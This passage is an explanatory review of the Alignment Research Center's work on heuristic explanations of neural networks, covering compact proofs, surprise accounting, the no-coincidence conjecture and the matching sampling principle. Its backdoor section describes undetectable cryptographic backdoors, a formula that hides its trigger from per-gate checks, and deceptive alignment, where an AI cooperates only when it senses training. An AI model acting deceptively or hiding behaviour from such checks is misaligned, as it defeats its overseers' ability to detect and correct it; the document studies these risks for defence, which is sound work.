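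Many of the networks without a guarantee turned out not to follow the proposed procedure, which supports using proofs to test understanding. But a worthless guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation. An earlier published account of the same task yielded a guarantee of 0% for every network, even though it contained true observations, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of it into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic.

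Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. They explained the nonlinear layer, which earlier work had left as a black box. Each neuron acts like a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the neurons approximate the area. This explanation let them bound the error on all inputs in time proportional to the number of parameters. In their main example, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the size of the quantity calculated, while the actual error was between 3% and 5%.

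Gross told Filan in 2025 that the project began as an attempt to obtain proofs and became a way of grading explanations because proofs were so hard to get. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical analysis of interpretability, also presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation found by other means.

One obstacle was that a person had to write a new proof for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a separate network that represents activations in many layers as combinations of a few active features. The researchers tested the idea on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. To bound the error at each layer, they multiplied the previous layer's bound by the most that the layer could magnify an error, then added any new error. If every layer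 could double an error, the bound on an initial error would grow 1,024-fold over ten layers. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual nonlinear layers but not for the whole model, so automatic proofs remain possible only "in principle".

Conventional verification tools have continued to develop too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest between eight teams on 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems. But most work on verifying networks has aimed at local claims, such as the claim that a small change to a particular image won't change the label the network gives it.

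For larger networks, local claims are easier to prove but cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines two attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, that earlier researchers had found to detect repeated words. One head's behaviour provably survived perturbations of size 0.0005 on all 60 prompts tested, but the other's did so on only 1.7% of them. At size 0.002, neither head passed. The result reveals a difference between the heads that ordinary inspection would miss, but it applies only to small perturbations of those 60 prompts.

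### Surprise accounting

A proof gets two scores, its length and the tightness of its guarantee, and there is no obvious exchange rate between them. ARC's alternative puts both kinds of failing in the same unit, bits. An event with probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

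The first term counts what we must accept without a reason, such as arbitrary choices or patterns that happen to hold. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains once we know all this. A lower total means a better explanation.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, so there are 256 possible combinations. The top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The output is TRUE for all 256 combinations, and we want to know why.

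With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so 256 TRUEs in a row carry 256 bits of surprise. Checking every combination doesn't improve this score. Writing the 256 results into the explanation removes the surprise but adds one bit to its length for each result, so the total is still 256 bits.

First, the final gate is an OR gate. It could as easily have been an AND gate, so specifying it takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

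Next, we consider the NOT gates. Each place in the top half where a NOT gate could go has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers, either both do or neither does. Stating these 15 regularities takes 15 bits. They make the two halves tend to disagree, but the tendency weakens by half at each layer because we haven't yet noticed any pattern in the AND and OR gates. By the final gate, the correlation is −0.125. This raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125% and leaves 91.17 bits.

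Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying this for all seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits. Now the bottom half is the negation of the top half, since "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A or not B". One half is TRUE for any input, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation (bits) | Surprise that remains (bits) | Total (bits) |
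|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| A list of all 256 results | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof. The two before it are not, but they still earn credit. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then negating it, so there should be no better explanation. If the circuit had computed a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, the best explanation might be to treat its output as random.

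The intermediate step saves only 0.08 bits, although the final explanation depends on it. An automated search that looks for immediate improvements could easily miss such a step.

### Does the measure work?

Surprise accounting handles selective arguments well in simple cases. Suppose someone proves the values of only 300 positive terms in the earlier sum of a thousand. There are about 2⁸⁷⁶ ways to choose 300 terms from a thousand, so the choice adds 876 bits of surprise if it has no justification. The proofs also move the estimate away from the true total of 0, which adds about 101 bits. With no arguments, a total of 0 has only about 5 bits of surprise.

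Surprise accounting resembles two established ideas in statistics. The Bayesian information criterion penalizes a model for each adjustable parameter and for fitting the data badly. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. But these are normally used to choose a model, whereas surprise accounting applies to a model we already have. The shortest description of the 256 results is "always TRUE", which leaves out the circuit and so doesn't explain why it produces them.

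In compact proofs, the program that checks an explanation must never return more than the true accuracy, whatever explanation it receives. Wu and colleagues point out that merely asserting a high accuracy therefore gains nothing. Surprise accounting has no such checker. Instead, it counts the surprise of the restatement itself, which depends on what we treat as a random alternative. "Always TRUE" adds few bits of surprise if we compare it with other short phrases, but 256 bits if we compare it with all the possible lists of results. ARC's example uses random circuits made only of AND, OR and NOT gates. If the final gate could have been any of the 16 possible operations on two inputs, noticing that it was OR would have added 4 bits instead of 1. ARC has acknowledged that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and that it has not resolved the problem.

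This matters more for a trained network, whose parameters are not choices between two kinds of gate. Noticing that a parameter is close to zero adds to the total by an amount that depends on how precisely we record the parameter and what values we think it might have had. Some behaviour may also have no short explanation. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, the best explanation may be a lookup table, which the Alignment Research Center would accept unless another explanation had a lower total.

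The circuit example also begins with a fact we can check completely, whereas for a large network we don't know whether the reassuring statement is true. ARC proposes establishing a weaker statement by sampling, finding the best explanation for it, and seeing what that explanation implies about other inputs. For example, someone who knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time would probably still settle on the 23-bit explanation, which implies that it always outputs TRUE. This plan is reasonable if the common and rare behaviours have the same cause. But a rare failure with a separate cause adds almost nothing to the total surprise, so a search for the lowest total may miss it.

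No one appears to have published a total surprise for a trained network. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, came nearest with a heuristic explanation for the networks that find the largest number. It roughly follows the 95.3% proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are. *ARC formal verification*, awestover's notes on this work, lists surprise accounting among the open questions. The 2024 plan was to write a generic explanation with adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to minimise its total surprise, ideally while the network was training. ARC's later goal of beating random sampling does not require deciding what counts as a random alternative.

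| | Proof | Heuristic explanation | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumes** | The formal statement captures the property and inputs we care about | Parts of the network are unrelated unless an argument connects them | Future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs |
| **Costs** | Either checking a huge number of cases or finding enough structure to avoid it | Finding the important structure, at a cost nobody yet knows for large networks | One run per sample, and four times as many samples to halve the error |
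| **Can go wrong** | The guarantee may be true but too weak to use | Missing structure or selective arguments can make the estimate badly wrong | Rare failures may not appear, and correct answers don't reveal their cause |

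## Whether every regularity has an explanation

Surprise accounting can rank explanations, but it can't guarantee that a good one exists. If part of a network's behaviour has no explanation shorter than a list of everything the network does, even a perfect heuristic estimator would have no useful explanation to work from. ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from mathematics, where people trust many statements that nobody has proved.

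### Why mathematicians trust unproved statements

Most mathematicians believe that π is a *normal* number, meaning that every sequence of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would if the digits were random. But no one has ruled out that every digit of π beyond some point is 0 or 1.

In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2023) defends the belief that π is normal. He argues that if it were not, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and almost any reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. No pattern has been found in the 62.8 trillion digits calculated so far.

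The first step relies on what Gowers calls the *no-coincidence principle*: when something happens in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. He regards this as a lesson from experience, not a theorem. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925...

The number e^(π√163) is so close to a whole number that the chance of this happening by accident is around one in a trillion. Number theory explains why, because it gives a natural way to write the number as a sum whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and whose other terms are all tiny.

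The reason for a regularity doesn't have to be a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, Alignment Research Center, 2025) gives the example of Chebyshev's bias. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic argument for why this happens, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

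Gowers counts an unlikely event as outrageous only if it also has a simple description. The six digits of π starting at the 20th decimal place are 626433. The chance of getting exactly those digits was one in a million, but nobody looks for a reason, because they have no simple description, as 000000 would. The first thousand digits do contain six 9s in a row, which Gowers finds surprising, but not enough to demand an explanation.

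Jacob Hilton of ARC put this in terms of bits. The principle applies only when n bits can describe an event and the event's probability is far below 2⁻ⁿ. For example, ten bits can pick out any one of about a thousand possibilities. If each has a probability of 1%, about ten of them will happen by chance.

### A version about circuits

A trained network has a much lower loss than a network with random parameters, and ARC treats this as the kind of coincidence that must have a reason. (Facts about the outside world are a separate matter. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by a former ARC researcher, points out that a network may learn that "Obama" follows "Barack" without there being any deeper reason for it.) Researchers outside ARC were divided on ARC's intuition, and an informal claim is hard to settle by argument, so Neyman stated a formal conjecture about simpler objects.

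The circuit C is reversible, meaning that every gate can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. It takes and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of them has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we expect about a million such cases. P holds only if there are none, and the chance of that is about e^(−2²⁰), or one in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, and there are fewer than 10^70,000 of these for n = 20. So we shouldn't expect even one of them to satisfy P by chance.

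Some circuits do have this property. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n ones. This is not a coincidence, because the reason is visible in the circuit.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is always a reason of this sort and that someone could write it down. More precisely, it claims that there is an efficient algorithm V, called a verifier, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π (again, not the number) and either accepts or rejects. Two things must hold:

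- For every circuit with the property P, some reasonably short π makes V accept. "Reasonably short" means that its length grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no π makes V accept.

Here π serves as the explanation in a heuristic estimator. Unlike a proof checker, V may accept a circuit that lacks the property, as long as it doesn't do this for too many random circuits.

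### Why only 99%

If V had to reject every circuit without the property, its acceptance would prove that a circuit had it, so every circuit with the property would have a short, easily checked proof. This is a strong requirement, because one bad input is enough to refute P for a circuit, but confirming P means ruling out all 2²ⁿ candidates. Neyman shows that the stricter version is equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that if short certificates can always confirm that a solution exists, then short certificates can also confirm when none does. Most complexity theorists think this is false, and so does ARC.

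Under the 99% clause, V only has to detect that a circuit is non-random in some way that might produce the property. It could start by counting the gates of each type and accepting any circuit with an unusual mix.

For a harder case, consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. There are now only 2ⁿ relevant patterns, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros after the scrambling, so the chance that none of them does is about 1/e, or 37%. Circuits of this kind that have the property look like those that lack it. Since V has to accept every circuit with the property, the advice "the first n bits are untouched" must be enough to make it accept, even though the property is false for most such circuits. A mathematician would call V's answer wrong in those cases, but the advice is sound as a heuristic argument because it makes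 the property an ordinary coincidence instead of an extremely unlikely one.

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. The follow-up post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions.

ARC reached this formulation after several failures. In the first version, the supposedly surprising property was that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so the property wasn't surprising. A verifier could also succeed without any advice by trying a few random inputs. ARC also considered a version about random graphs with far too many triangles, but it was true for an uninteresting reason.

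### What a proof or a refutation would mean

If the conjecture is true, a suitable V would check heuristic arguments about circuits, and finding one would be a step towards the estimator that ARC described in 2022. Neyman doubts that anyone could prove that V works. The standard axioms of mathematics probably can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance, however unlikely that is.

Refuting the conjecture would be just as awkward. The obvious way is to exhibit an infinite family of circuits that have the property but no short advice. However, a proof that they all have the property could itself serve as the advice. Neyman replied that a refutation could still be indirect, showing that every possible V fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit. He wrote that if this happened for a reason beyond a flaw in the conjecture's wording, ARC might lose faith that neural networks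 are explainable in its sense and change direction.

There is little evidence so far. ARC randomly sampled small circuits with the property, and in the ones it looked at, the reason for the property was immediately obvious. We don't know whether this remains true for large circuits. In a reply in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC says many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

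One sceptic in that discussion argued that the general principle is almost certainly false. Some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and some patterns hold for a very long time before they break, so it would itself be a coincidence if the two never occurred together. The sceptic also cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*, that often the quickest way to learn what a simple system does is to run it. The sceptic thought that replacing proofs with heuristic arguments would not help, because any formal system for heuristic arguments has blind spots of its own.

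Hilton replied that most such truths are not surprising. A particular program that stops after exactly 100 steps needs no explanation, since many programs stop at some point and one of them had to stop there. This answers the part about arbitrary facts, but not the part about blind spots. A critic could build a circuit that has the property only if some unprovable statement is true. But such a circuit would look nothing like a random one, so V could accept it for that reason alone, without settling the statement.

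That defence also shows that the conjecture is a weak claim. V can be right about a circuit without understanding it, and Neyman concedes that the advice might have no natural interpretation as a description of structure. Nobody doubts that a trained network has structure, but ARC needs to know what that structure implies about the network's behaviour, such as how often it will fail. The conjecture would be most informative if it were false, because then even this weak kind of explanation would sometimes be missing.

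### When a random network is a fair baseline

The conjecture is about circuits, so it also has to be restated for neural networks. To do that, we first need to know what a random network does, since a property is a coincidence only by comparison with what we would otherwise expect. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when a network with random parameters behaves like a random function, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs.

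The answer depends on the activation function σ, the nonlinear function in each layer. The outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and

E[σ(z)] = 0,

where z is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that is symmetric about zero, satisfies this condition. The popular function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, does not, because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 from it fixes the problem.

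Take two different inputs and follow the correlation between the values that they produce at a given neuron, over the random choice of parameters. Dunbar and Aaronson scale the parameters so that the variance stays at 1 from layer to layer. If the correlation at one layer is k, the correlation at the next is

(c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + ...),

where the coefficients depend only on σ, are never negative and add up to 1. The first one, c₀, is the square of the average of σ, divided by the average of σ². If the average of σ isn't zero, every neuron passes on a shared offset whatever the input, so even unrelated inputs become correlated. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 grows to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three layers, and in a deep enough network it approaches 1, so the network hardly distinguishes between its inputs. With the shifted ReLU, the correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and continues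 towards 0.

A deep random ReLU network that gave much the same output for every input would not be showing any remarkable structure, but the same behaviour in a tanh network would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC's first version of the conjecture failed because of this difficulty, which is closely related to the unresolved question of what to treat as a random alternative in surprise accounting.

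Dunbar and Aaronson propose replacing reversible circuits with random neural networks that have zero-mean activation functions. The unlikely property would be that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. They don't claim to know whether the conjecture holds for these networks. Their result relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth, which doesn't happen in real networks. The result also describes networks before training, but training produces the behaviour that ARC wants to explain. The theorem therefore gives a baseline for a coincidence but doesn't explain why one occurs.

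### Reasons that nobody can find

The conjecture promises that good advice exists, not that anyone can find it. Cryptography gives a strong reason to worry about the difference.

*Obfuscation* transforms a program into a form that nobody can understand. Barak stresses in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* that reverse engineering must be infeasible, not merely tedious, like reading a securely encrypted message without the key. Cryptographers have a precise version, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two programs with the same size and behaviour. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to construct it from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

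An obfuscated program is not a counterexample to the no-coincidence principle, because the original program explains its behaviour. Advice containing the original program and the obfuscator's random choices would let a verifier check that the two programs match. But a person with only the obfuscated program could not recover that advice.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies what this means for detecting hidden behaviour. A *backdoor* is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on an input called the trigger. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must produce a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender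 receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which from the input and a complete description of the function.

The trigger's randomness matters because an attacker who could choose the trigger could start with a function that already had a backdoor and remove it, and the two cases would look the same to the defender.

How well the defender can do depends on the class of functions and on the available computing power:

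- **With unlimited computing power**, the defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and not otherwise. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from random samples and takes a vote on what the answer should have been.
- **With limited computing power**, the defender can still win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Some artificial classes are defendable but not learnable, so defence can be the easier task.
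- **For general circuits of reasonable size**, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

The attack behind the last result uses a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker makes a "punctured" key, which works for every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the correct answer there. The altered function is an obfuscated program containing the punctured key and a wrong answer for the trigger, so it differs from the original on one input out of 2ⁿ. The defender has the complete code and the trigger but can't tell whether the stored answer is right.

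In simpler classes, a defender can sometimes detect a backdoor from the model's structure. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input. If a tree has a thousand endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an endpoint 30 or more tests deep. So a defender can count the tests applied to an input and treat a very long path as suspicious. This takes one run of the tree and no samples.

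Such defences are fragile, though. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. Written in the obvious way, the formula contains a part that is almost never true on random inputs, which would alert the defender. Read rearranged it so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defender checking each gate for unusual activity would find none, even though the backdoor uses no cryptography.

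Christiano and colleagues compare a backdoor to *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are absent. The comparison isn't exact, because no attacker designs a trained network and its trigger need not be random. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, like Read's formula. The learning-based defences are also unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process produced the deception.

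### Watching the structure form

ARC answers that a model's developer has more than the finished weights. In the backdoor game, a defender with the original key could run the unaltered function on the suspicious input and compare the outputs. The developer of a neural network has the training data and can observe every step of training. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training adds it to the network and to turn the record into advice for an estimator. The estimator would receive each new fact the model learned, so a harmful plan that depended on science unknown to people should still show up in the estimate.

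ARC considers this monitoring necessary as well as helpful, because cryptographic arguments suggest that extracting everything a model has learned from its finished weights would be completely infeasible. It suspects that watching a network form may be closely related to writing a short description of it. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, and the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every one of its weights. In a sense, then, a short reason for its behaviour exists. But using that reason would mean repeating the whole of training, which would produce the same unexplained network. Useful advice might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

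This reply deals with the theorem. The theorem is about a defender who sees only the finished function, and its construction depends on a secret that the attacker keeps. Gradient descent involves no such secret, because the starting parameters, the data and the algorithm determine the outcome. A developer who saves all three has all the information that determined the network.

But this information may be hard to use. Each training step changes a huge number of parameters slightly, and nobody labels the change with what the network has learned. If the network's computation is tangled from the start, every snapshot in the record of its training may be tangled too. The approach depends on each step adding so little that its meaning is easy to find, given an explanation of everything before it. This is plausible, but the theorem provides no evidence for it. ARC's later conjecture about explaining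 a network during training is an attempt to make it precise.

The reply also doesn't help anyone who didn't observe the training. A company that downloads or builds on a model trained by others has no record of how the model's structure formed. The same is true if somebody tampers with the weights after training, which is the situation the backdoor game describes most directly.

The Alignment Research Center says it has no complete way of encoding structure as advice and does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of doing so. It hopes to find good toy examples in simple models of computation, and it describes continued failure to find them as "a huge red flag".

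## The matching sampling principle

For years ARC tried to define a good explanation without a clear pass-or-fail test. The properties it listed in 2022 didn't single out one estimator, and surprise accounting depends on what we treat as a random alternative. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton recalled making some progress with bits of surprise but finding it confusing to say why an explanation needed that property. In 2025 ARC began to judge explanations by their usefulness instead. A good explanation should let an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does, using the same amount of computation.

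ARC chose this quantity because estimating it could help developers make catastrophic outputs less likely. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A developer could search for kinds of input on which the detector's average output is high, and train the model to lower that average. Both steps require good estimates of the average, and sampling is a very slow way to get them when catastrophes are rare.

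Knowing the structure of the computation can greatly reduce the compute needed for the estimate. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector that outputs 1 only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that the detector outputs 1. Estimating that chance by sampling the detector's output would take roughly 10¹⁸ runs, but three million runs are enough for rough estimates of the three separate probabilities.

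### Stating the principle

Let M_θ be a neural network with a fixed architecture M and parameters θ. It takes a string of random bits x as input and returns a number. M can include a generative model that turns the random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals. We want to know the average output, E_x[M_θ(x)].

Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs estimates the mean output with an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance, and takes 1/ε² times as long as a single run.

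ARC's first version of the *matching sampling principle* (MSP) sets this performance as the standard for a heuristic estimator. For every architecture M there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. For every ε, G should then meet these conditions:

- It runs in time of order Time(M_θ)/ε².
- Its squared error is at most ε² Var_x[M_θ(x)].
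- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the structure of M_θ.

ARC limits the length of π partly because it hopes to learn the explanation alongside the network, which would be too slow if π were much larger than θ. It also appeals to the no-coincidence principle, because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more independent structure than could fit in its own description.

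This version doesn't work, because π could consist of the correct answer, which G would simply copy. To rule this out, ARC gives the network a second input c, called the context, and asks for the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The explanation may depend on θ but not on c. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average, and no explanation of reasonable length can list all those averages. It has to contain something that helps with most contexts, such as a description of how the network works.

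G only has to be accurate on average over c, because ARC considers accuracy for every c too strong a requirement. If M treated c as a computer program and ran it, G would have to predict the behaviour of even the programs that are hardest to predict, with no advice about them.

### Why sampling might be beatable

Random samples are representative with high probability, so it isn't obvious that deduction can match sampling. ARC's argument starts with a circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs when a naive calculation predicts 50%. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit must cause it.

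One possible cause is that gates share inputs, which also caused errors in the gate-by-gate estimator for Boolean circuits. For the formula (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃), presuming independence gives a probability of 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8. Once π includes the fact that x₂ is shared, G can correct the estimate without evaluating the formula on any inputs.

Another possibility is that only the first ten of the circuit's hundred input bits matter. There are then 1,024 cases, and the output may happen to be 1 in about 502 of them. Chance alone typically produces a deviation of 16 from half, so this deviation of about ten needs no further explanation. π should contain only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and G should use its computing time to check the 1,024 cases.

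If G has time for only 512 cases, it should check those and assume that half of the others give 1. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for a sampler that runs 512 random inputs. The improvement is modest because the 1,024 outputs have no structure left to exploit, which is why the principle is limited to matching sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this doesn't follow from the principle.

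Some sampling methods are better than simple averaging. *Importance sampling*, for instance, draws important inputs more often and reweights the results. Any such method is a program that takes random bits and returns an estimate. If we treat that program as the architecture M, the principle roughly implies that some mechanistic estimator does at least as well in the same time. Hilton therefore described the strongest forms of the conjecture as claims about every sampling method. The same trick almost removes ε from the statement. An architecture that runs the network m times and averages the results has 1/m of the variance, so a principle stated only for ε = 1 would also cover ε² = 1/m.

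### What counts as mechanistic

The principle would be nearly trivial without the word "mechanistic", because sampling already meets the time limit and, on average, the error limit. The word refers to the deductive reasoning that ARC already wanted from heuristic estimators, in which checking one input changes the estimate for another only if π contains a reason for the change.

Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs and the only argument in π gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. G runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampler would estimate that the average is 1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants G to return 100/2ⁿ, which is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ when n is 100, because the unchecked inputs keep their default estimate of 0. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is far too low. ARC responds that there must then be a short explanation of why it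 always outputs 1, and that G should return 1 only when it has that explanation.

Michael Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives an example from number theory. The Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The goal is to estimate the average of λ(i) over the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. A sampler checks m random numbers, adds up the results and divides by m. A mechanistic estimator can add up the same results but divide by 2³⁰.

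For example, among the numbers 1 to 8, three have λ = +1 and five have λ = −1, so the values of λ sum to −2. Someone who took these eight numbers as representative would estimate an average of −0.25. The mechanistic estimate is −2/2³⁰, or about −0.000000002.

This estimator assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the value at one number carries no information about the value at another. Mathematicians have proved the first assumption, in the sense that the average tends to 0, but not the second, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Winer concedes that an estimator like this could perform terribly. ARC claims only that if the independence assumption were false, there would be an argument showing why, and the estimator could take that argument as advice.

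G can be mechanistic and still choose at random which numbers to check. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, G cannot assume that they are correlated in general, even if it drew the samples from its own mechanistic model of an earlier layer.

Such strictness makes sense if the network might be deceptively aligned, because its good behaviour on the checked inputs would then be no guide to its behaviour on the others. Winer describes the aim as breaking a large, frightening object into pieces that can't conspire. Studying neurons one at a time wouldn't be enough, because deception would lie in how they interact, so the pieces need to be both simple and independent of one another.

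The rule has an exception for data about the world. We can't deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so we have to measure it. Winer argues that such measurement is safe because training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimised the world's parameters in that way. For example, if inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, we can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically.

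Nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic". Hilton said that within ARC there were very few borderline cases left, and that he could usually say with confidence whether an algorithm counted as mechanistic. But he acknowledged that people outside ARC could not check this for themselves, and that a formal definition would make the work much easier.

The principle can gain support without a definition of "mechanistic", because someone can produce an algorithm that everyone agrees is mechanistic and show that it matches sampling. Refuting it does require a definition, because someone would have to prove that for some architecture no mechanistic estimator is good enough. Without that proof, a failure to find an estimator may only mean that nobody has thought of it yet.

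### Building the explanation during training

The principle as stated so far is only that a good explanation exists. A second version, called *train and explain*, is a more precise form of ARC's plan to find one by following the network through training.

Let T be a training algorithm that takes a string of random bits s and returns the trained parameters θ. The bits determine the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that takes the same s, returns an explanation π, and runs in time of order Time(T). The explanation must let G match sampling on average over both c and s. In practice, E would run alongside training.

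If E takes as long as T, producing and explaining a network takes twice as long as producing it alone. ARC considers that a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe. The original principle is the special case in which T and E have unlimited computing power, so that T can find the worst possible parameters and E can find the most helpful explanation.

### Must the explanation be checkable?

Neither version requires G to check that π is true, whereas the verifier in the computational no-coincidence conjecture must reject false advice about most random circuits.

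In the train-and-explain version, ARC thinks checking is unnecessary because the conjecture guarantees accuracy. The developer runs E, so nobody else can supply a misleading π. However, the guarantee is an average over training runs, so it allows large errors on a few of them.

ARC also argues that some useful advice can't be checked. Suppose T tries many random values of θ and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can observe this and record in π that θ has an unusually high average by chance, but it has no short proof of this, so G has to use the advice without verifying it. This complicates the idea that π should describe structure and leave out chance. ARC's refined position is that π should leave out chance features unless the training process selected for them.

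A version with checkable explanations would have to give G more time, by a factor of |θ|, the length of the parameters. Suppose each θ defines a random function, and someone picks the θ whose average output is furthest from 50%. Because they choose from 2^|θ| functions, the squared deviation is roughly |θ| times its normal size. G can compensate by checking |θ| times as many inputs, but for a network described by a billion bits, every estimate would then take a billion times as long. ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible.

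### One estimator for every program

The principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, but an estimator that worked for one particular M would prove the principle for all of them. Let M be a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, stopped after a million steps. Then θ is itself a program, and any other architecture with its parameters can be written as such a program using a fixed number of extra bits.

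In a variant of this case, θ is empty and the random context c is itself the program, so G gets no advice. ARC calls the resulting claim "arguably bold". Every program has some chance of being drawn, so as ε shrinks towards 0, G's estimate must converge to the right answer for every program whose output varies. G would probably have to search for structure by itself.

ARC suggests a way to connect this case to the one with advice. If structure in θ would mislead an estimator, understanding that structure should make it possible to write θ more briefly. The explanation could then be a shorter program that quickly reconstructs θ. If that program can't be shortened further, it should behave like a random one, and an estimator that works for random programs should work for it too. ARC is unsure whether E could learn the shorter program during training.

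### Random half-spaces

The first problem ARC solved in this framework was geometric. A vector v defines a half-space, the set of points x whose dot product with v is not negative. Given k random vectors in n dimensions, the problem is to find the probability that a random point lies in all k half-spaces. This is also the probability that all k neurons are active in a one-layer ReLU network with random weights. The vectors are the context and θ is empty, so G needs no explanation.

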